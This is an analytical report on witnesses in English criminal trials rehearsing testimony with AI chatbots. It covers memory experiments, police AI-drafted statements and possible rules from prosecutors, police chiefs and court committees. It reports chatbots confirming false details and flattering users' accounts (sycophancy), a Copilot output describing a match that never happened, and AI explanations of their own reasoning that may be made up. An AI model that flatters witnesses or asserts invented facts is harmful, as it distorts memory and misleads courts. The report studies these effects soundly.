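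A witness who is asked about AI use might forget one conversation and say no, and the defence could then find that conversation and call them a liar. This would be the satellite litigation APIL raised, but in front of a jury. In a case that depends on the complainant's credibility, it could do more harm than the conversation itself. The witness should therefore be able to correct the answer at any time before cross-examination, and the judge should be ready to stop questions about trivial omissions.

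Witnesses also need to know what will happen if they say they used AI, or they will have good reason to say nothing. The rule could state that a yes permits only a narrow request for the conversations the witness has described, and never by itself a full download of the phone. The existing limits on phone searches already support this approach, but a complainant deciding how to answer will not have read them, so the prosecutor would have to explain the protection before asking the question.

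It cannot be a complete guarantee. If the conversations refer to messages that could help the defence, fairness may require the police to look for those messages. No one could promise that the jury will not hear about the AI use, either. The judge could exclude a conversation about where to park, but not one containing 24 suggested answers about consent.

The defence solicitor could put the same question to defence witnesses other than the defendant. Defendants are more difficult because they do not have to give evidence and may not decide whether to do so until late in the trial. Their lawyers must be able to take them through the allegations, so a question about whether "any person" has gone through the evidence would not suit them. Their exchanges with AI may also be privileged.

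Defendants who testify could be required to answer yes or no about AI use while the conversation itself stayed private. That seems even-handed, but a jury that heard only "yes" would have to guess what the AI had said, and might guess wrongly. A compulsory warning is probably safer. Before the defendant gave evidence, their lawyer would confirm to the judge that they had explained the ban on coaching, including coaching by AI. Prosecutors could reasonably object that this requires less openness from defendants than the rule would require from complainants. The justification would be that the defendant risks prison and has rights against self-incrimination that a complainant in the same trial does not need.

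The judge would have to give the warning to a defendant who has no lawyer, and would need to word it carefully. The defendant is entitled to prepare their own case and may have used a chatbot for all of it, from understanding the charge to planning a closing speech. In the same conversation, they may have asked how to explain a text message, and the chatbot may have written the explanation for them.

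## Whether AI preparation changes testimony and a jury could tell

The Court of Appeal trusted jurors to allow for the AI's influence on C's answers, but the defence did not. Both positions rest partly on psychological claims, which researchers can test.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people rehearse a real, distressing event with a chatbot and then face cross-examination. But researchers have tested parts of this situation, and the results depend heavily on what the chatbot does.

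### When a chatbot supplies false details

In the best-known experiment, *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent film of an armed robbery and split them into four groups of 50. One group went straight to a memory test. The other three first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One of the five mentioned the place where the robbers dropped off their car, though they had arrived on foot.

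All three groups got the same questions, one from an online form, another from a chatbot with a fixed script, and the third from a GPT-4 chatbot that commented on each answer. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to back up the false details. It told people who accepted the car that their answer was correct and their attention to detail "commendable". The table shows how many of the five false details people in each group accepted.

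| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot that confirmed errors | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the day, the scripted chatbot did not do significantly more harm than the form, so the confirmation seems to have mattered more than the chat format. People in the GPT-4 group were also about twice as confident in their false memories as people in the first group, but their confidence in true memories was no different.

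These percentages are shares of answers, not of people. The researchers counted any answer on the "yes" side of a seven-point scale as a false memory, which would include weak guesses. Even people who had seen no misleading questions accepted one in ten false details at first and one in five a week later.

Researchers disagree about how to count false memories. Chan and colleagues cite a replication of the "Lost in the Mall" study in which 35% of participants reported a false childhood memory of getting lost. According to Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*, researchers who later reanalysed the replication's data found that none of the participants had formed a fully false memory, and that many had described real events or doubted the invented details.

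The 2024 chatbot also differed from C's because it played a police interviewer and the researchers supplied its false details. A witness's own chatbot has only what the witness types, plus anything it makes up. The experiment shows what can happen when a chatbot keeps asserting a false detail, but not how often that happens when someone prepares for court.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment, but the same group ran a related one. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, some discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. The misleading chatbot produced more false memories than any other condition, including the honest chatbot, so talking to an AI does not by itself distort memory to that extent.

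The abstract says that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that this increase was too small to rule out chance. Hedrih also reports that people who talked to the misleading chatbot were less confident in what they recalled, whereas in 2024 the chatbot had made people more confident in their errors, so it is unclear whether a misled witness would sound more or less certain. The participants were also remembering an article they had just read, which is very different from remembering an assault.

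Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested possible remedies in another experiment, *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*. They gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-written police report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired people's memory of the incident. Actively checking the report for mistakes, or watching an officer's body-camera footage, largely reduced this effect. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, the same researchers call the protection "partial".

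Complainants can do something similar by watching their recorded interview before court. That might help them notice where a chatbot has changed their account, but the interview shows only what they said earlier, while the body camera showed the incident.

### When a chatbot says the account is strong

Chatbots often flatter people without being told to, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Chan and colleagues think it could entrench false memories. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced they were in the right.

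That study was about opinions, not memory, but a large body of older research examines how praise affects eyewitnesses. *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony* (Lebensfeld and Smalarz, 2022) summarises it. In a typical experiment, a witness picks someone from a set of photographs and the person running the test says the choice was right. A 2014 analysis combined results from about 6,200 mock witnesses. Among those who had picked the wrong person, about 29% of those told they were right were very confident, compared with 6% of those told nothing. Praised witnesses also remember having had a better view and having paid more attention.

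Praise raises the confidence of mistaken witnesses more than that of accurate ones. This narrows the difference in confidence between them, which makes it harder for a jury to tell them apart.

The AI documents reassured C in much the same way. But the person praising a witness in these experiments appears to know the answer, while a chatbot cannot check what happened on the night. Some witnesses will realise this and give the praise little weight, though nobody has measured how many.

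### When a chatbot mostly asks questions

A chatbot can also help memory. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025) tested a chatbot that asks simple questions and stores the answers. Of 90 mock witnesses, a third answered the chatbot ten minutes after the event, a third answered a human interviewer, and a third gave no early account. All had a full interview a week later.

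The chatbot group then recalled an average of 57 correct details, compared with 52 for the human-interview group and 38 for those who had given no early account. About 89% of what the chatbot group said was accurate, compared with 85% for the group with no early account. The number of errors did not differ significantly.

This supports early questioning, which helps preserve a memory while it is fresh. It offers much less support for using a chatbot years later. ChatCharlie also did not comment on answers or suggest any.

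The wording of questions can also affect testimony. *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* (2026) reports two experiments with children who had witnessed a staged event. Children answered standard memory questions more accurately when AI, rather than a human, had handled the friendly opening conversation. When AI wrote the memory questions, each question drew out more correct details but also more errors about central details. The AI used fewer of the open-ended questions that experts recommend.

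The experiment closest to C's situation had only 28 participants. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed them a confusing 36-second film of a robbery and asked them to write a witness statement with GPT-4. Thirteen used GPT-4 unmodified. The other 15 used a version that the researchers had set up to follow an official guide to questioning eyewitnesses, with open questions and no leading ones.

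Left to themselves, some people asked the chatbot only to tidy their language, while others submitted a statement it had written from start to finish. Some users of ordinary GPT-4 asked it what they might have missed, though it presumably had no access to the film.

An hour later, both groups averaged about 24.2 on a 50-question memory test. Everyone had used a chatbot, so this does not show that it was harmless. The groups were also so small that the researchers could reliably have detected only a difference of about five questions or more.

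Zhou and colleagues did find that people who used ordinary GPT-4 judged the intruder more harshly, although this was the only one of four such measures to differ and could be a fluke. They also found that people in the guided group who felt they had a clear memory tended to score better on the test. Users of ordinary GPT-4 showed no such link, but those who felt sure of the event also tended to trust what the chatbot wrote. If this difference holds up in larger samples, a witness's certainty would be a poorer guide to accuracy after unguided preparation.

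### Rehearsing for cross-examination

The most relevant experiment on rehearsal did not involve AI. In *The tractability of eyewitness confidence and its implications for triers of fact* (Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay, 1981), researchers staged a theft in front of 80 people who did not know it was an experiment. The witnesses then tried to pick out the thief from photographs, and some chose an innocent person. A researcher playing a prosecutor told half of the witnesses that the defence would try to discredit them and catch inconsistencies, and suggested they rehearse answers to likely questions. The rest had no briefing.

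The briefed witnesses were more confident under cross-examination, mainly because the briefing made the mistaken ones more confident. Confidence was some indication of who was right only among witnesses who had not been briefed. The 152 mock jurors who watched 38 of these cross-examinations were significantly more likely to vote guilty if the witness had been briefed.

As far as the published summaries show, the "prosecutor" gave the witnesses no answers. This bears on a question *FGD* left open, whether a list of likely questions without answers is coaching. Rehearsing their own answers may be enough to make mistaken witnesses more convincing, so deleting the suggested answers from the AI documents would not have removed every risk.

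The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from rehearsing and how much from the warning about the defence. It also measured confidence in identifying a stranger, while C knew the defendant and the dispute was about what happened and whether C consented.

Later work described by Lebensfeld and Smalarz supports the same conclusion. In two 1996 experiments, researchers staged an interruption in a classroom and then questioned students about it several times. Students became more confident in the answers they had repeated, but no more accurate. A witness who goes through the same 24 questions every evening for a week might gain the same unwarranted confidence.

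Preparation that avoids the facts of the case has had better results. The researchers Louise Ellison and Jacqueline Wheatcroft ran mock-witness experiments in England in the early 2010s and found that people given guidance on how cross-examination works answered more accurately and made fewer errors than people given none. A likely reason is that lawyers' questions are often hard to follow, and a prepared witness is more likely to ask what a question means instead of agreeing with it.

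This roughly supports the line the law already draws between familiarisation and coaching. It is also evidence in favour of the chatbot limited to court procedure, though the guidance in these experiments did not come from a chatbot.

### Whether witnesses know what influenced them

The defence could ask a witness which answers came from the AI, but even an honest witness may not be able to say. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot and sometimes without. A week later, the participants had to say which ideas and sentences they had produced with AI.

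Participants did worst when the work was partly theirs and partly AI's. When AI supplied the idea and they wrote the sentence, their odds of correctly naming the source of the idea were 95% lower than when they had done everything alone. A drop in odds of that size would take someone from being right 19 times in 20 to being right about half the time, no better than chance. Participants also overestimated how well they had done.

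Preparing for cross-examination often mixes the chatbot's work with the witness's, since the chatbot may suggest a point that the witness then puts in their own words. But a witness can check that point against their memory of the event, which isn't possible with an idea for solving ocean plastic. The result may therefore overstate the problem for central facts, but it seems a fair warning about phrases, reasons and small details.

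Witnesses are better at remembering that something happened than at judging its effect on them. In a 1998 experiment that Lebensfeld and Smalarz describe, 90% of witnesses correctly reported the feedback they had received on their choice of photograph. But on every measure, most said the feedback had not influenced them, and those who denied any influence were affected just as much as the rest.

### What jurors do when they know

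Experiments with mock jurors give less reason for confidence than the courts' own experience of juries.

In a 2014 study by Smalarz and Wells, people watched witnesses testify and decided whether each had picked the right person. They believed 70% of the accurate witnesses and 36% of the mistaken ones. When witnesses had heard before testifying that their choice was right, people believed about 63% of both groups.

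Lebensfeld and Smalarz then tested whether cross-examination would solve this. They filmed 128 students who had watched a man swap bags at an airport and tried to identify him. Half had chosen correctly, and half of each group had been told "Good job! You got the guy". The questioner asked about this praise, challenged witnesses who denied it had affected them, and told them what research had found. Most of the praised witnesses admitted it might have influenced some of their evidence. Another 128 people watched the testimony, half of them with the cross-examination included. Those who saw the cross-examination were no better at telling accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.

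This is the best experimental support for the defence's argument at Lewes, because the viewers knew about the influence and still could not correct for it. Cross-examination can help, though. In a 1979 experiment, tough questioning helped viewers spot mistaken witnesses better than gentle questioning did, but the experiment did not include witnesses whose memory had been contaminated.

A jury in *FGD* could compare C's interview with the suggested answers, whereas the airport witnesses had given no earlier testimony. Viewers would probably have done better if they had seen each witness hesitate over the photographs before being praised, but nobody seems to have tested that.

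Lebensfeld and Smalarz also asked viewers to work out who was right, whereas jurors who cannot tell only have to count that doubt against the prosecution. The 2022 experiment was not designed to test whether people would do this, and no judge told the viewers to.

Research on judges' directions is mixed. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error*, a 2014 review, concluded from limited research that jury instructions did not protect against eyewitness error. Several of the studies it covered tested the standard American instructions, which list factors for jurors to consider.

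A British experiment suggests that the content of the direction matters. Helm (2021), in *Evaluating witness testimony*, gave 411 people a short murder case that rested on two eyewitnesses. Before reading it, some saw a basic direction that an honest and convincing witness can be wrong. Others saw a fuller direction explaining how false memories form, with examples from research. The rest saw neither.

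The basic direction did not measurably improve people's knowledge of memory. Of the people given the fuller direction, 71% accepted that witnesses sometimes identify someone they have seen in another context, compared with 49% of those given no direction. The share who agreed that things other than accuracy can affect a witness's confidence rose from 74% to 87%. Helm concludes that the fuller direction also helped people apply this knowledge to the case.

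On this evidence, telling jurors to "treat the witness's answers with caution" would probably do little. When a witness has prepared with AI, a useful direction would explain that a suggested answer can come to feel like a memory, that the witness may not notice, and that rehearsal can make someone sound surer without making them more accurate. Helm also recommends giving such directions before the evidence, because jurors start building a story of the case as they hear it. That was impossible at the first trial, but a judge at the retrial could do it.

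Directions can also make jurors too sceptical. Helm cites American research in which instructions made jurors sceptical of both strong and weak witness evidence. Jurors could then disbelieve a complainant's accurate account because the complainant had asked a chatbot for help.

Helm's participants read a summary online and decided alone. Real jurors watch the witness, hear both barristers and discuss the case with eleven others. These conditions might correct individual mistakes or spread them, and none of these experiments shows which.

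### An experiment that would come closer

Researchers could not ethically test this on complainants awaiting trial, because the experiment would itself coach them. They could use another real and frightening event that left an independent record. Cyclists whose helmet cameras filmed a collision would be suitable, provided that no claim or prosecution was pending. The study might run as follows:

1. An interviewer records each cyclist's account within a few days, without showing them the footage.
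2. About a year later, the researchers randomly assign the cyclists to four kinds of preparation. One group watches its own interview and does nothing else. The other three also watch it, and then practise likely questions on paper, practise the same questions with a chatbot, or use a chatbot that suggests answers and praises the account.
3. A barrister who does not know which group each cyclist is in cross-examines them, partly on matters that the first interview did not cover.
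4. The researchers compare the answers with the camera footage, the interview and the full chatbot record, prompts included. They score accuracy and confidence separately, and look for details or wording that first appeared in the chatbot's replies.
5. Mock juries of twelve watch the interview and cross-examination and discuss a verdict. Some know nothing about the preparation, some see the chatbot's replies, and some see the replies and also hear a full direction. A further group sees the prompts as well.

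The paper group would show whether any harm comes from AI itself or from rehearsal of any kind. The last group of juries would show how much the missing prompts matter.

Each group would need roughly 150 to 175 people to detect a fairly small effect of about a third of a standard deviation. The study would need at least 600 cyclists in total, so several universities would have to recruit together. A smaller study could drop the paper group, but then it could not show whether the chatbot was any worse than a notebook.

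Even the full study would leave out some of what worried the court in *Momodou*. Its cyclists would be honest, so the researchers would also need to ask another group to defend a false account, to see whether a chatbot helps a liar more than it helps a nervous truthful witness. A collision is also unlike an alleged rape by someone the complainant knows, where the dispute may be about consent and video footage could not settle it.

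## Which bodies could make rules or guidance, and what they have done

A search on 5 December 2026, six months after the judgment, found no rule or guidance on witnesses using AI to prepare from any of the three bodies the Court of Appeal had named. The police had acted on a related problem, officers using AI to write statements for court. That is probably easier to deal with because chief constables can give officers orders. Complainants don't work for any of these bodies, so anything the bodies issue has to reach them through an officer, a prosecutor, a judge or a web page.

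### Police chiefs and the pause on AI-written statements

The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) brings police chiefs together to agree common policies, but it cannot make law or command a force. According to *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a Home Office factsheet published on 9 June, each chief officer makes the decisions about AI and answers for them to a locally elected commissioner. The government has paid the NPCC to write AI guidance for forces. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for officers, publishes that guidance on its website.

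A warning to witnesses could take the same route. The NPCC would agree the wording, and each force would pass it to detectives and to the staff who keep in touch with witnesses after a charge. An officer is usually the first official a complainant speaks to about the case, and complainants are more likely to listen to someone they have dealt with for two years than to a notice on a website. But a force could decline to use the wording, and many defence witnesses never deal with the police.

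The main police action on AI in evidence came from PoliceAI, a national centre that grew out of the AI team at the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC). It formally opened on 10 June with about 50 staff and £75 million from the Home Office over three years, according to the NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice* (2026). The College of Policing hosts the centre, which serves all 43 forces in England and Wales.

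PoliceAI had intervened before its official launch. IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported on 8 June that several forces had started using commercial AI products for court statements and other criminal justice work before anyone had fully assessed them. *Police told to hit pause on AI-generated court statements*, an article by the compliance company VinciWorks, reported that the forces were turning officers' interviews into court statements and preparing disclosure documents. Alex Murray, who runs PoliceAI, had told some of the forces to stop until they had proper assessments and safeguards.

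Murray intervened only in some cases, although some of the coverage makes this sound like a national ban. It is also unclear how far the instruction was binding. According to the Home Office factsheet, published the day after the news broke, PoliceAI will not make ethical judgements about whether forces should use a particular tool, and chief officers keep that responsibility. A chief constable would still be unwise to ignore the national centre, especially if a defence barrister might later ask why.

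The concern was accuracy. In Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026), the computing lecturer Simon Thorne cites West Midlands Police, who used material from Microsoft Copilot about disorder at a football match that never took place. Thorne also warns that an AI system's explanation of how it reached an answer is not an audit trail, because the system may make that up too. He thinks a person should check every important claim against the original evidence, and accepts that this would use up some of the time AI saves.

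None of these reports links the pause to *R v FGD*, which the press had not yet noticed. The pause would not have affected C, who used AI privately and not on a police system. PoliceAI's remit includes protecting criminal justice from false evidence generated by AI, but that probably means deepfakes and forged documents more than a witness practising answers.

PoliceAI still wants officers to use more AI. It is developing a tool to prepare and check case files, with pilots in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027. The factsheet lists transcribing witness statements among the promising uses. If forces adopt these tools widely, officers who warn complainants about AI will have to explain why the police may use it on complainants' words when complainants may not. A good answer is that transcription should leave the account unchanged, but officers will need to know it.

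### An officer's AI-written statement in *R v Gibson*

The Court of Appeal dealt with a police officer's use of AI in *R v Gibson* on 22 September 2026. As Dolan and Hill recount, Jerome Gibson had pleaded guilty to causing grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a blade and two offences of damaging property, and had been sentenced to 44 months in prison. He sought permission to appeal against the sentence, partly on the ground that the prosecution had relied on a victim personal statement that an officer had produced with Copilot.

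The officer had asked for the "most impactful victim personal statement possible", concentrating on the knife offence but covering the abuse as a whole. In the instructions, the officer quoted the sentencing guideline and said that the statement should put the case in the higher harm category.

The sentencing judge seems to have recognised the result as advocacy, and took from it only that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim had feared he meant to kill her. She had said both in her interview. This ground of appeal therefore failed, though the appeal judges condemned what the officer had done.

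*Gibson* differs from *FGD* in ways that affect what a rule would need to cover. In *Gibson*, a judge received the AI's text as if it were the victim's own account. In *FGD*, nobody offered the AI documents as C's evidence, and the concern was that C might have absorbed some of their content. The victim in *Gibson* is not reported to have taken part in the prompting, whereas C sought help. Gibson had admitted the offences, so the judge only had to disregard some overwrought writing when sentencing, but the verdict at Lewes depended on whether jurors believed C.

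The judges decided both appeals based on the effect of the AI, so misuse, even by a police officer, does not automatically undo a case.

A ban on officers drafting statements with AI would have prevented what happened in *Gibson* if the officer had obeyed it, but it would have made no difference to C. The pause and the *Gibson* judgment are the clearest official action on AI and witness evidence in the criminal courts since *FGD*, but neither changes anything for witnesses who prepare by themselves.

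Dolan and Hill treat AI as only the means by which the officer corrupted the evidence. They point out that officers routinely write statements for witnesses, which is proper if the statement records the witness's own uninfluenced account and keeps to the facts, and if the witness has read or heard it before signing. As a quick reform, they suggest changing the statement of truth so that the signer either confirms that AI did not produce the statement or discloses that AI helped. Without waiting for a national rule, House of Lords committees have recently started asking for disclosure of AI use in the written evidence they receive, and some coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths, have issued directions on AI-generated submissions.

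In June, IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (2026) reported a criminal inquiry into whether a Derbyshire Constabulary officer had used AI to create evidence in several cases. By August, according to Police Professional, the force had suspended a detective and a review of several rape convictions was under way. The detective had allegedly told a chatbot to write case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions. Prosecutors had not yet brought any charges. In October, TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reported that the police watchdog was investigating a senior Derbyshire officer for alleged gross misconduct. None of these reports identifies the officer as the one in *Gibson*.

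### The Crown Prosecution Service

The CPS can reach complainants most directly. Its website has pages for witnesses and a separate guide for victims of rape and serious sexual assault, which they can read without waiting for an official to call. A few sentences about AI would also fit easily into the guidance on prosecutors' meetings with witnesses. That guidance governs prosecutors, so a witness who ignored the advice would break no CPS rule, though they might break the ban on coaching.

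The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) can also issue guidance to the police that carries more authority than the NPCC's. The Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the CPS, issued the *Director's Guidance on Charging, seventh edition* (2026) under section 37A of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, and it came into force on 17 November. It applies to prosecutors and to every investigator who asks the CPS for early advice or a charging decision. Defendants and others may be able to challenge a decision that goes against the guidance.

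The charging guidance would be a good place to address the problem in *Gibson*. It could require officers to tell the prosecutor whether AI had drafted or reworded any statement in the file. It could also prompt them to find out before charge whether a complainant had discussed the events with a chatbot before the recorded interview. Early advice, which the guidance recommends in serious and sensitive cases, would let police and prosecutors agree on a narrow request for those conversations.

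The charging guidance is less suited to the situation in *FGD*, because people prepare for cross-examination long after the decision to charge. A complainant might receive a warning two years too early and forget it by the time it mattered. The pre-trial meeting is a better time, though it may be too late for some witnesses, since a person who dreads cross-examination may start rehearsing as soon as they have a trial date.

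Changing the charging guidance need not take long. The Director can revise it to reflect new case law, and a focused, substantive revision would be numbered version 7.1. The November edition came out more than five months after *FGD* and nearly two months after *Gibson*. Its introduction describes changes to disclosure in magistrates' courts and to how files reach prosecutors, and does not present the edition as a response to either case. No CPS warning to witnesses about AI was known as of 5 December.

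### The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee is the only one of the three bodies that makes law. Section 69 of the Courts Act 2003 lets it make rules on practice and procedure in the criminal courts. The rules bind the court and the parties. A complainant is not a party, so a rule would mostly put duties on other people. It might require the prosecutor to ask each witness about AI before cross-examination, require the defence to do the same with its own witnesses, and set a deadline for giving the judge the answers.

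The rules already help complainants indirectly. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made by the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, changed rule 3.8, under which courts must generally let an independent sexual violence adviser sit next to or near the witness. Under Part 22 of the rules, the defence must apply in writing before the trial to use evidence of a complainant's previous sexual behaviour. That could matter if a complainant's chatbot conversations mention earlier partners, as they easily might. Disclosing the conversations would not allow the defence to question the complainant about everything in them.

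According to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026), the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee agreed that procedure rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. On the same reasoning, the committee probably could not declare evidence rehearsed with AI inadmissible. But it thought that rules and practice directions could require experts to state in their reports what regulation applies to them. Requiring a witness to say whether AI had influenced a written statement would be much the same kind of rule.

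The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee also has limited power to issue guidance. Its *Meeting on Friday 20th March, 2026* (2026) records its view that a shorter, combined set of guidance on preparing cases for trial might help but lay beyond its statutory powers. A plain-English leaflet for witnesses might fall outside them too. At the same meeting, members heard about progress with guidance on court procedure for defendants without lawyers. That guidance is now public, and whoever maintains it could add a paragraph on AI, which would reach some of the people whom professional rules do not cover.

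The June meeting took place eight days after the judgment. Two of the members present had taken part in the appeal, Mr Justice Griffiths as a judge and Paul Jarvis KC as counsel for the prosecution. The minutes record no discussion of witnesses and AI, although papers for the meeting may well have gone out before the judgment. In March, AI had come up only when members welcomed offers to show them rules rewritten with it.

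The committee had also nearly finished its second set of amendments for the year before it could have considered the court's suggestion, since members signed them at that meeting. The first set mostly took effect in April. Among other things, it changed how parties object to written witness statements, according to Lexis+ UK. The government's *Statutory Instruments* list shows only these two sets for 2026.

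The committee was due to meet again on 24 July and 2 October. No rule or draft rule on witnesses' use of AI had come to light by 5 December. The committee also had a lot of work arising from Sir Brian Leveson's review of the criminal courts. The second part of the review addressed four recommendations to the committee, and members counted at least fourteen others that would probably need changes to the rules or practice directions if the government accepted them. The chair expected this work to take some months.

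The criminal committee might also prefer to wait until the civil authorities have decided what to do with the Civil Justice Council's recommendations, which are now before them. In June it likewise put off a final decision about experts until its counterpart for the family courts had decided on a similar proposal. Waiting would be sensible for written statements, though less so for recorded interviews.

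The three bodies can easily meet, because the Director of Public Prosecutions and a chief constable representing the NPCC both sit on the committee. They could agree there who will warn witnesses and who will ask them about AI, and then each issue the part that falls within their own powers.

### Bodies the court did not name

The Lady Chief Justice may have the most useful power, which is to issue the Criminal Practice Directions. These apply to both sides. The announcements page of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee (2024) attributes the October 2023 changes to her office, not to the committee. When a witness's evidence runs overnight, judges warn the witness not to discuss it with anyone. A practice direction could tell judges to add AI to that warning. It could also set a standard question for advocates to ask before cross-examination.

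Practice directions can change quickly. The Academy of Experts' *Criminal Procedure Rules changes for experts* (2025) describes a November 2025 amendment, in effect from 18 November, that added requirements about what experts disclose in their reports. As of early December 2026, there was no known practice direction on witnesses using AI to prepare.

The Ministry of Justice publishes the guidance on Achieving Best Evidence interviews, which could add a question about complainants' earlier chatbot conversations. It is also responsible for the Victims' Code, which sets out what victims can expect from the police, prosecutors and courts. The Code already gives victims the right to make a personal statement, as the Sentencing Academy's *Victim Personal Statements* (2024) explains. It could also give them a right to a clear explanation of how they may prepare, including what they may ask an AI.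 Because the Code places duties on public services, officials would be responsible for providing that explanation.

Official guidance under the Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 also covers the role of independent sexual violence advisers. Advisers often see complainants during the long wait for trial, when complainants are most likely to turn to a chatbot. The guidance could include a request that advisers pass on the warning. Requiring them to report every complainant who admits to using AI would be a mistake, because complainants would stop confiding in them, and not every complainant has an adviser.

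The ministry has spoken about AI in the courts only in general terms. In late November, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reviewed published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 affected by undisclosed use of AI. Many involved invented legal citations, including one from a CPS lawyer that month. The Guardian published the findings, and the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес summarised them in *Поліцейський з Англії попросив ШІ написати показання так, щоб суддя заплакав* (2026). The ministry replied that it was taking steps to keep any use of AI in court safe and controlled. The count misses any case in which a witness rehearsed with a chatbot undetected, and most such rehearsal may go undetected.

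The College of Policing writes Authorised Professional Practice, the national standards that officers should follow, and could include a warning to witnesses in its material on investigations. Its standards would carry more weight in a disciplinary hearing than an informal NPCC message, although they too apply only to the police.

Lawyers' professional bodies have been quicker to produce guidance on AI. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas* lists guidelines for legal practitioners from the judiciary, the Bar Council, the Law Society and the Solicitors Regulation Authority. Such guidance is unlikely to reach a complainant, but it matters more for defence witnesses, whom the defendant's solicitor usually contacts. If the police and CPS warned only their own witnesses, a professional rule requiring defence solicitors to give the same warning would mean both sides'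 witnesses were treated alike.

### Guidance or binding rules

Guidance is usually quicker to make than rules. The change to rule 3.8, which is mainly about who may sit near a witness, was uncontroversial but still took six and a half months from agreement to coming into force. The committee agreed the substance on 20 March, and members signed the final version on 12 June. UK Parliament's *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026) gives 29 June as the date the change became law, after which either House had a limited time to annul it. It came into force on 5 October. The Director could amend the charging guidance much faster, and the CPS could change a web page in an afternoon.

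Six months after *FGD*, no body has issued new rules or even guidance, which is faster to produce. The harder task is probably deciding what the guidance should say. If an official tells complainants which questions they may ask a chatbot, a defence barrister might quote the answer at the next trial.

People who want binding rules on police AI argue that voluntary promises have failed. Liberty's *Predictive policing* points out that all the chief constables in England and Wales signed a covenant in 2023 committing them to transparent and accountable use of AI, but the West Midlands error came afterwards. The human rights group JUSTICE, in *New standards body needed to stop ‘AI wild west’ in policing*, calls for a body with the power to set basic technical rules for every force. Their case is fairly strong for officers' use of AI. A rule might not have stopped the officer in *Gibson*, who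 already had a duty to record the victim's account honestly, but requiring officers to keep their prompts and attach them to the file would make such conduct much easier to catch.

The argument does not apply well to witnesses. A binding rule needs a consequence for breaking it, and none of the available ones is good. Excluding the evidence could end the case, which would punish the complainant and the public for something a witness did out of nerves. Prosecuting the witness would be far too harsh in all but the worst cases. But if a judge had just ordered an individual witness not to use AI overnight and the witness did so anyway, they could be in contempt of court, and few people would think that unfair.

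It therefore makes more sense to put binding duties on professionals and give witnesses advice. The prosecutor's duty to ask about AI should be in a rule or practice direction, because the answer affects what the defence receives, and whether the question is asked should not depend on which prosecutor has the case. Any limit on searching the conversations a witness reveals should also be in a rule or practice direction, because a complainant can rely on a limit that binds the police and the court, whereas a reassurance in a leaflet may turn out to mean little.

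Any warning could deter complainants, and nobody seems to have measured how much. Some might take it as another sign that the authorities suspect them. Others might withdraw because they think an earlier conversation has already ruined the case. These risks are greatest if the warning is given at the first interview, mentions perverting the course of justice, and comes without any other help.

A notice sent with the first trial date would avoid some of this. It might read:

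> Please do not use an AI chatbot to go over your evidence, predict questions or suggest answers. It could affect what you remember, and the defence may ask you about it. If you have already done this, tell the officer in your case. Many people use AI, and telling us will not by itself stop the trial. We may need to see those conversations, but that does not mean we will search your whole phone. You can visit the court before the trial, watch your interview again and ask the Witness Service what to expect.

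The wording does not promise that the witness will face no consequences, because someone who used AI to invent evidence might be committing an offence. It also does not advise against asking a chatbot how courts work. The Court of Appeal's advice was wider, so the CPS and the senior judges would have to approve the wording first.

The solicitor could send defence witnesses the same notice, with "your solicitor" in place of "the officer in your case". The sentences about telling someone and handing over conversations would need to change, because the defence has narrower disclosure duties.

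The last column of the table gives the position on witnesses preparing with AI, as far as a search on 5 December 2026 could establish it.

| Body | What it can issue | Whom it reaches | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPCC | National policy and guidance for forces | Officers, if their force adopts it, and complainants through them | No guidance found. PoliceAI told some forces to pause AI drafting of court statements, which concerns officers only. |
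| CPS | Web pages for witnesses, guidance for prosecutors and charging guidance | Witnesses directly through the website, and prosecutors and investigators through guidance | No warning to witnesses found. New charging guidance took effect on 17 November. |
| Criminal Procedure Rule Committee | Binding rules of procedure | Courts and parties on both sides, and witnesses through them | No rule found. The 12 June minutes do not mention the subject. |
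| Lady Chief Justice | Criminal Practice Directions | Judges, advocates and parties on both sides | No direction found. |
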